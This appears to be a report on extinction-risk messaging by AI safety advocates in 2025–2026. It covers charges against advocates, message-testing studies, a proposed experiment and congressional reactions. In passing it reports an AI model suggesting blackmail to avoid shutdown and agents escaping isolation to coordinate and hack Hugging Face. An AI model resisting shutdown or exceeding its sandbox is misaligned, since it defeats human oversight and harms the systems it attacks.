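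Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums in American elections, have made a similar charge against advocates who don't work for Anthropic. Committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump say that "doomers" hold back American progress and promote rules that would favour Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the AI safety movement's most influential donors, and both did invest early in Anthropic. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from the investment would go to philanthropy.

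Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk of many advocates being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. That worry hardly applies to MIRI or PauseAI, which call for a halt to frontier AI. A halt would hurt Anthropic at least as much as its rivals, so the charge of regulatory capture is weakest against groups that call for one.

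### Paid messengers

In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) describes as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. He relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the think tanks and nonprofits that warn about AI. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had enormous potential benefits and unprecedented risks, and that leaders of both parties shared this view.

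The grants are real, but they can't show that donors manufactured the public's distrust. According to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, people rank existential risk last among their worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships. If donors had manufactured the distrust, the subject they paid for would probably rank higher.

Some of that money has gone to people who make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's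 effects on society, although they could choose to cover jobs instead of catastrophe. The reporting doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but Andreessen, a venture capitalist, dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as propaganda fuelled by "unaccountable dark money".

"Dark" is a poor description of the payments, because ControlAI's founder and the Future of Life Institute's head of communications were willing to discuss them with a national newspaper. Their openness doesn't mean every viewer knew about the payments. Sponsorship also lets a group borrow a presenter's reputation, much as ControlAI's briefers rely on Hinton's. In the SciShow deal, ControlAI paid to reach Hank Green's audience even though he doubted its central claim. Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", but he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions, and had given critics of AI hype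 unsponsored interviews.

The evidence of exaggeration is better than the evidence of secrecy. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Spartz may well believe everything he says about the danger, but a viewer who later reads the paper could reasonably feel misled about the experiment's main focus.

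Supporters of the industry pay influencers too. A WIRED article reposted by the Tech Oversight Project describes a campaign to promote American AI. Its reporter discovered the campaign when the marketing agency running it invited the reporter to take part. In one example, a family and sports influencer posted about how AI helped her stay organised. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of super PACs, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Anyone who thinks paid advocacy discredits a message would have to discount the messages of both sides.

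### Ideology and standing

AlgorithmWatch objects to longtermist reasoning without accusing anyone of lying. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Müller and Spielkamp argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present harm, including human rights violations. They add that probabilities for human-level AI come from expert opinion, not from repeated trials like coin flips. They also suspect that the method neglects slower routes to disaster, in which the loss of rights weakens democracy and leaves societies unable to cooperate in a crisis.

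They come closest to alleging bad faith when they say that longtermism "conveniently" concentrates on risks that don't threaten AI companies' profits. An AI company can fund research on controlling superintelligence, look responsible, and keep selling products that harm people now. This is a reasonable suspicion about companies, but it doesn't fit the candid groups very well. Nothing would threaten those profits more than the prohibition ControlAI wants. Soares also rejects arguments from tiny probabilities, and his case for a halt doesn't depend on the interests of future generations because he expects people alive today to die.

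AlgorithmWatch also says that longtermism and effective altruism fit well with the politics of the current US administration, which now looks doubtful. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon called for "Americanism, not effective altruism" and its head, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. Effective altruists are an easy target for a Republican government because 70% of those who answered a 2024 survey leaned left and some in the movement have argued for open borders. Many on the left also dislike them. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as only slightly to the right of Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil".

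Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money behind both camps has pushed policymakers to take sides for or against AI safety as a whole. If so, an attack on a group that states extinction risk openly may also hurt one that softens its message, and careful wording will do little to protect it.

METR has also been accused of bad faith, though it mainly measures what AI models can do and sounds about as neutral as anyone in the field. Foundation for Freedom Online used that neutrality against it, describing a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who want to oversee AI as similar people once oversaw social media. Its evidence was that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither fact shows whether METR's measurements are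 accurate.

Attacks on a person's standing need even less evidence. Weiss-Blatt objected that the documentary put Yudkowsky, "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic", next to Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist. Yudkowsky did write one, but he also founded the institute that has worked on this risk for longer than any other candid group. He could not have avoided the remark by changing how candidly he spoke about extinction, though a less alarming message might have kept him out of the film.

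### What accusers thought was hidden

OpenAI's lawyers targeted Encode, and critics attacked METR despite its restraint, although advocates of moderation had expected critics to leave moderated groups mostly alone. Advocates of candor were closer to right in expecting charges of a hidden agenda to fall mainly on moderated groups, but explicit advocates faced such charges too. Goertzel and Pirate Wires both accused Coxon, who had been extremely explicit about extinction, of concealing something.

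The accusers differed in what they thought was hidden. Critics of the Horizon fellows suspected them of bringing a belief about extinction into Congress without disclosing it. Coxon's critics alleged hidden friends and helpers, though Goertzel allowed that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". None of the accusers in the table said that MIRI, PauseAI or ControlAI secretly believed something different from what they told the public.

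Only the Horizon story much resembles the exposure that Soares warns about, in which a listener discovers that an advocate has a larger fear than the one they stated. OpenAI suspected Encode of working for rivals, and the super PACs suspected safety groups of helping Anthropic. One possible reason opponents chose these accusations is that so many moderated groups have published their worries about catastrophe that there is little to gain by revealing them. Another is that an accusation involving billionaires is easier to understand. Alfour, an ally, made the most direct complaint that fellow safety organisations were saying less than they believed.

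Critics attacked both kinds of group over money and ideology, and did so much more often when regulation looked likely. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine kinds of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR, and others said that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine were long-standing, and all spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

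Johnston attributes much of this to accounts linked to the White House, the AI industry and the political groups it funds. He concludes that the accusation of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He has his own quarrel with the industry, since OpenAI subpoenaed the group he heads. He also selected accounts because they spread these attacks, so his data can't show what share of all critics have industry ties, and he admits that some of the heaviest posters have none. The timing is more informative, because the targets had a much larger audience that week but hadn't become less honest.

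### From profit to publicity: the charges against Coxon

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and people soon asked whether he stood to gain. By the next day he had an answer to the most obvious charge, that he would make money if his warning pushed up the company's value. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, reports that he had left before any of his shares vested.

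A week after the resignation, Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards human-level AI, raised a different objection. He said that Coxon, whom the public had heard described as a programmer alarmed by his own work, had been part of the effective altruist world before he joined an AI company. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. In 2022 he received a scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, reportedly of $20,159, though Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". Goertzel concluded that Coxon had already believed the laboratories were dangerous when he joined them and had chosen when to say so.

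That would make the resignation weaker evidence that something inside Anthropic had changed Coxon's mind, as many people probably assumed, but it would not make the warning insincere. Coxon also was not hiding his plans, since he told TIME that he hoped to keep explaining AI's likely course to the public.

The third charge may be the most damaging because it concerns Coxon's own insistence that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. On 24 September Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a PR firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. One unnamed source added that the firm had booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Smith (2026) covered the story on the conservative site RedState the next day, in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

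If the sources are right, Coxon's private conduct did not match a public statement, though the mismatch concerns publicity, not belief. Hiring help with hundreds of interview requests is ordinary. Pirate Wires would have had nothing to report if Coxon had disclosed it on the first day, and the disclosure would have done Coxon little harm.

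## Experiments and message tests on extinction framing

In the argument about Coxon, nobody can separate how people reacted to the word "extinction" from how they reacted to who he was, whom he knew and what else was in the news. Experiments can, because researchers decide who hears which message and can keep the rest the same. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested extinction warnings on members of the public, though not all of them had that much control. At first they seem to disagree, because extinction came last in two of them but left at least some listeners more worried or more convinced in the other three.

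The researchers measured different things. Belief is how likely someone thinks an outcome is, and concern is how much it worries them. Mobilisation means moving people to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a representative. Trust is whether people think the speaker is honest and competent. Someone could leave a lecture believing that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and worry about it, but take no action and distrust the lecturer.

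### What people choose when messages compete

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The respondents came from online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers by age, sex, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

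The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* presents the work as a joint project with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State. The researchers write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them and the rest of the AI safety community to act, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction framing fail.

The survey used best-worst scaling, also known as MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent answered 15 questions and so saw each message about 3.3 times on average. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. Forcing people to choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, which is that many people rate nearly everything highly.

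A simple way to score a message is to subtract the times people picked it as worst from the times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose respondents picked one extinction message as best 600 times and as worst 1,130 times (these figures are invented). Its score would be

(600 − 1,130) / 3,540 ≈ −0.15.

A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

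People chose one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores across all 18 messages must average about zero, and some will fall below zero however persuasive the messages all are. If 2% of people would write to their representative after reading nothing, 5% after reading about extinction and 8% after reading about jobs, the extinction message would more than double the number of letters but could still come last. It could also come last, with the same scores, if it put people off writing. The test can't distinguish these cases because it had no group that read no message. It found that people considered existential risk less compelling than five alternatives, which is not enough to support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that it is "not an effective theme for engaging the public".

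In the American test, messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, with the most support from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst. These results are modestly encouraging for a security framing and much more encouraging for a near-term one.

Three messages is a small sample for a theme. The mental health score was low largely because of one sentence, in which a speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that sentence, the theme averages zero. The researchers found that theme usually mattered more than style, but one clumsy line can evidently lower a theme's ranking by a place or two.

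The paper's summary also overstates how uniform the result was. It calls existential risk the weakest theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. PauseAI and similar groups need volunteers, so young people may matter more to them than the average voter does.

Even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

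### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction framing does badly. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the information that reminded them. The researchers therefore expect a slogan like the title of MIRI's book to catch people's attention and then drive them away.

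The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. Someone who saw the first doubling and assumed the same increase every four months would expect it to grow only tenfold. Warnings that AI could soon improve itself depend on this kind of acceleration, so they may sound absurd to anyone who imagines steady progress.

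The third is the self-reference effect, which is that people remember and engage with information more easily when they can relate it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The nearest most people have come is a film, which makes the danger easier to picture but also easier to dismiss as fiction. (*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes the third barrier differently, as the lack of any survivor to root for, but this isn't in the original paper.)

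All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI. In a footnote, they discuss an awkward case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion and policy even though it showed destruction on an enormous scale. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. That explains how viewers could relate to the film, but not why thoughts of death didn't make them turn away from it.

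Their search data raise a similar doubt. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide. A child's death also reminds people of their mortality, yet it led them to look for more information. Extinction's distance from everyday life seems to explain the earlier lack of searches better than fear of death does.

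The effect of a warning might depend on whether it leaves people feeling hopeless. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* describes a British study in which people who felt fear about climate change tended to support climate policies more, while those who felt dread tended to support them less. The researchers define dread as overwhelming fear combined with a sense that the outcome is inevitable. If the same is true of AI, advocates can safely mention extinction as long as they explain how people could prevent it. The correlation doesn't establish that dread reduces support, because people who already think policy is useless may feel more dread as a result.

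Social Change Lab's study, described next, found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This needn't contradict the climate research, since supporting a policy takes less effort than acting on it. But the finding is uncomfortable for advocates in the year of the firebombing at Altman's home, because the obvious people to be angry with are a few executives.

### From choosing a message to signing a petition

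Asking people what would make them act is a poor substitute for observing whether they do. Social Change Lab, the British group that studies protest movements, tried to address this with a trial in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a technology founder, reports that the trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their plans before they collected the data. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

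Social Change Lab had set out its original plan on Manifund, a website where researchers ask for funding. It requested $52,750 for a project that combined experiments with historical research and interviews. The experiments would divide a representative sample among eight conditions to compare different messages. The researchers would measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The plan allowed for about 1,600 participants, and the finished British trial had more than twice as many.

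The lab's funders in the year before the proposal included the craigslist Charitable Fund and the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion. A result that puts environmental harm first suits a lab with that background. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to adjust an analysis to get the result they want, but it doesn't stop them from writing a better message about the subject they know best.

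The founder doesn't explain how the lab built the index. If the lab had simply scaled the scores from 0 for the weakest message to 100 for the strongest, extinction would have scored 0, not 14. A score of 0 may mean no effect, in which case the extinction message had about a seventh of the effect of the environmental one. Even then, the index wouldn't show how large either effect was. If the environmental message made 20% more of the participants willing to act, the extinction message would have persuaded about 3%. If the environmental figure was 3%, the extinction figure would be less than 0.5%, and both effects would be too small to matter much to a campaigner.

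By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* treats this as proof that the results weren't hypothetical. But the figure combines all the participants. It shows that many people will sign a petition put in front of them after reading about AI, not whether those who read about extinction were any less likely to sign.

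The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest drop in signatures among people who read about extinction, though it could have detected a large one. If the lab kept eight groups of equal size, each had about 433 people. With roughly 26% of them signing, the difference between any two groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also counted real signatures, using Change.org petitions in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They studied AI's economic effects, not extinction. They found widespread pessimism and little knowledge, and they write in their subtitle that "politicizing AI reduces mobilization potential". So advocates who start with jobs can't assume that worried people will become active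 supporters either.

Extinction ranked last in both the American and British tests, which used different methods. This is the best evidence so far that extinction is a poor choice for a short message meant to get strangers to act. The rest of the rankings differed. Jobs ranked first in the United States, where respondents had no environmental messages to choose from, but well behind the environment in Britain. Children did well in the United States, while the British trial had only a broader category of harm to relationships.

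This still doesn't settle which message an advocate should use, because people persuaded by a milder message may be worth less to an advocate trying to prevent extinction. If we treat the British index as a rough guide to the share of listeners each message persuades, the extinction message persuades 14 people for every 100 persuaded by the environmental one. The environmental message is then better only if each person it persuades is worth more than 14% as much as one persuaded by the extinction message, even if nobody discovers that the advocate fears extinction. For the jobs message, the threshold is 14/58, or about 24%. Soares would probably put the value below both thresholds, and the founder well above them.

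### Concern about other harms

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, people who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about more immediate harms.

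People can apparently take on a new worry about AI without giving up an old one, which is good news for advocates who fear hurting their allies. But when Suresh Venkatasubramanian said he feared that extinction would crowd out other subjects, he was talking about Congress, which has a limited number of hearings and votes. Members who worry about several AI risks could still have time for a bill on only one of them.

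The experiments are also evidence against the strong version of the first psychological barrier, that people automatically reject any message about mass death, because hearing such a message made people more concerned. They may well push the thought away later, which would help explain why greater concern need not lead to action.

Polls over time are harder to interpret. The founder cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say this concern has held steady at around 60%, and cite the foundation's own survey as an example. The figures may come from different questions. Even a real fall wouldn't show that the warnings had backfired, because millions of people started using AI and got used to it over the same period.

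### Belief before and after a talk by Soares

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about MIRI's book at a public event organised by Harvard's Division of Science, its library and a local bookshop. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions at the end. Audience members could fill in an anonymous survey before and after.

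The speaker at the event and his interviewer wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the companies interfered much with them. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value, so the median rose 20 points by moving up just one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

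| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The newcomers changed their minds most, and none of the 15 who had heard a little went down. If a blunt argument about extinction risk usually struck newcomers as ridiculous, we would expect at least a few to have become more sceptical. Two of the ten self-described experts went down and none went up, but that is too few to mean much. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to judge one of Kestin's objections, that AI systems trained on human writing might be easier to align.

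The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it was not typical. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. In the audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event raised the audience's agreement to 96%.

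The study also had no control group of people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Some in the audience may have given higher answers because they had just heard someone argue for them, though anonymity would have reduced that pressure. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who took the first survey didn't take the second. Those 40 would include any first-survey respondents who left because they disliked the talk. The researchers didn't report surveying anyone again weeks later, when the talk's effect might have worn off.

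### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

The source of a warning can matter as much as its content. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part. Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or say how many people took part, so its findings are best treated as tentative.

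In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The risks now seemed plausible, whereas in July they had sounded like fearmongering.

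Engagious had changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood, and replaced a claim that AI was making people dumber with one that AI was dehumanising. The firm also didn't assign people at random to one script or the other. The incident probably explains most of the difference in response, given how strongly people reacted to it, but nobody can be sure how much.

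The first round is bad news for ControlAI's briefers, who rely on the company heads' signatures. The conservatives in the focus groups may have suspected these men of exaggerating, as some lawmakers do. But Engagious didn't test the briefers' usual answer, that independent scientists signed too. A script quoting Hinton and Bengio might have done better than one quoting three men with AI companies to promote.

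Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the break-in, then raising future catastrophe and ending with specific rules. Its focus groups showed that this moderate approach can work, but they didn't show that opening with catastrophe fails. The firm had assumed from the start that present harms needed to come first, and it describes no script that opened with catastrophe.

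Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, participants in the first round supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. An advocate who wants only those policies therefore has little need to mention extinction to the public. MIRI wants a halt, which none of the six would bring about. It might find some encouragement among the conservative men who feared that American rules would leave China unrestricted, since most of them supported a binding international agreement.

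### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | What happened with extinction | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American message test | 1,063 adults | Preference among messages | Last of six themes | Seismic Foundation, Blue State and Centre for Future Generations |
| British trial | 3,467 adults | Willingness to act, plus a petition | Lowest score, 14 against 100 | Social Change Lab |
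| Three experiments | About 10,800 people in the US and Britain | Concern | Concern about catastrophe rose, other concerns didn't fall | Hoes and Gilardi |
| Harvard survey | 89 people at a talk | Belief | Average estimate rose by about 6 points | The speaker and his interviewer |
| Focus groups | Liberals and conservatives, number not given | Reactions to a script | Conservatives found it plausible only after hearing of a real incident | Engagious, for an unnamed sponsor |

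A message can raise concern more than hearing nothing would, and still lose to a message about jobs when people have to choose between them. People can also raise their estimate of a danger without seeing anything useful to do about it. Widespread worry is a poor guide to what will get people to act, even when the harm is more familiar than extinction. In Seismic's five-country survey, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, yet those subjects scored only 58 and 38 in the British trial.

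The studies also gave people very different amounts of time. The Americans compared single sentences, while the Harvard audience spent about an hour with Soares and heard him answer objections. A speaker can address most of the reasons to expect an extinction message to fail, such as its strangeness and its resemblance to films, in an hour but not in a sentence. So the message test is the better guide for designing a leaflet, and the Harvard survey, despite its faults, is closer to ControlAI's 45-minute briefings.

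### Trust in the messenger

None of these results measures whether people trusted an advocate less after the advocate mentioned extinction. In the American test, people judged messages with no speaker attached. Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were in their own estimates, not in Soares. Engagious came closest when it replaced the company heads with an incident, but this swapped a person's authority for a story rather than comparing two speakers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a question about trust, but it concerned AI developers rather than the people who warn about them. In that question, 42% of people thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

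Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, varied the messenger in an online experiment on AI and energy use. Attributing the message to a scientist rather than a journalist made very little difference. The content mattered more, since negative messages increased support for regulation. Advocates may therefore worry too much about who delivers their warning, though the experiment tested only fairly conventional sources, and neither was asking for a halt to a whole industry. It provides little evidence about how listeners respond to an activist they suspect of being a fanatic.

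The five studies didn't test lawmakers either, and results from the public may not carry over to them. Legislators hear from people with an agenda every day and often meet the same ones again, so they have more chances to notice an inconsistency and more reason to remember it. They also have to think about how a position will look to voters. A lawmaker might be convinced by a warning about extinction and still keep quiet about it, as many of those who praised MIRI's book in private have done.

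### An experiment that would measure the cost of candor

A direct test on the public could use one speaker and one policy request, such as compulsory independent testing of advanced AI. Researchers would show randomly assigned groups different versions of the same short talk. One version would open with extinction, one with cyberattacks and one with chatbots that harm children. In two more, the speaker would talk about chatbots, and the audience would then learn that the speaker's main fear is extinction. One audience would be told that the speaker had always said so on a public website, and the other that a journalist had uncovered it. A final group would watch something unrelated.

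Everyone would then rate the speaker's honesty and competence, estimate the risk themselves, say how worried they were, and have the chance to sign a real petition. The researchers would count each group's signatures separately and ask all the questions again a month later.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Extinction opening against unrelated video | Whether candor moves people at all, or puts them off |
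| Extinction opening against cyberattacks or chatbots | What candor costs, or gains, in trust and signatures |
| Chatbots alone against chatbots with an uncovered fear | The damage from exposure |
| Uncovered fear against published fear | Whether earlier openness protects a moderate advocate |

With 1,000 people in each group and about a quarter of them signing, the researchers could measure a difference in signatures to within about four percentage points. Every group needs to see the same policy request because people often object to the remedy rather than the warning, as MacAskill's potential donor did when he heard about stopping AI. A larger experiment could repeat every version with a request for an international halt, which would show how much of the hostility to candid advocacy groups is hostility to their policy demands.

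A campaign group that already publishes its fear of extinction would be best placed to run a test on lawmakers. It could email every member of a legislature, choosing at random whether each email opened with extinction or cyberattacks, and include a link to the same website in both versions. Both versions would be true, and any lawmaker who looked could find the group's full views. The researchers would record who replied, who agreed to a first and then a second meeting, and who eventually said something in public. Few legislators would fill in a questionnaire about a lobbyist's honesty, so a second meeting would have to serve as a rough measure of trust.

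A new group could compare two emails by sending each to half of Britain's roughly 1,700 lawmakers. If it got meetings with about one in ten, as ControlAI did, it would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points, such as 10% for one email and 14% for the other. With the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, it could detect a gap of about two points. Britain would be a poor place to run the test now because so many of its parliamentarians have already heard from ControlAI.

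The experiment would take up busy officials' time, and colleagues who compared their emails would spoil it. Campaigners would also have to accept that half their emails might use the weaker opening. Extinction Rebellion's British branch has already accepted this kind of arrangement. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with the group that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities and compared urgent instructions with polite invitations to local climate events.

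The researchers would need to send all the emails within a few weeks, since an incident like the one at Hugging Face could change how lawmakers reacted halfway through. They would have to repeat the experiment every year or two to test the false-alarm argument, because one round could not show trust declining over time.

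## Reactions in 2026 when incidents and company researchers raised the same alarm

Events in 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison of how lawmakers reacted, though nobody ran an experiment on them. In the spring, politicians heard about losing control of AI mostly from campaigners, scientists and the heads of AI companies. By mid-September, AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and researchers at Anthropic had said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Politicians clearly became more willing to discuss the danger, but it is harder to say why because so much happened within about ten weeks.

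### Unease in Congress before the summer

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, members raised worries ranging from chatbots handling government data and fake pornography to a military AI that might refuse on moral grounds to kill. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told members, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

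PauseAI US volunteers had visited congressional offices earlier that week, but nobody quoted from the roundtable mentioned them. Many members were openly worried about Mythos, which Anthropic was restricting to selected customers because of its hacking abilities.

Senator Bernie Sanders was already talking about humanity's survival, usually alongside other concerns. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes him on "the future of humanity" and her on surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* lists jobs, equality, connection and democracy as under threat, "and maybe the human race". The forum he held in April with other speakers on the existential threat put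 extinction first. So a member of Congress could raise extinction before the summer without being shunned, but few did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

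Sanders responded in August by writing to AI companies to call for a pause. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that he cited the incidents and the use of AI to create new viruses. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

Other politicians responded in ways that didn't require a view on extinction. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee would investigate, and demanded answers to 16 questions by 1 October. LaCasse quotes him calling the company's conduct "reckless". Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams notes that the guidelines would be voluntary. In November, California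 sued OpenAI over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

The break-in had a political advantage over a warning about superintelligence because it had a date, a victim and a company that politicians could question. A proposed data centre in a small town has the same advantage.

### What Congress heard from Anthropic's researchers

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a current employee, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Samuel Marks, another current employee, said it could happen in the next few years.

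These warnings were blunt, but they described extinction only as a possibility. Hubinger's figure is much closer to the 1–10% that MacAskill gives for an AI takeover than to the near-certainty in MIRI's book. The reaction to the Anthropic researchers therefore shows how Congress treats the claim that AI could kill everyone, but not how it would treat the claim that AI almost certainly will.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Even eighty members would be only 15% of Congress. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Solender also found more cautious members, such as Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who wanted "prudent policymaking" and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

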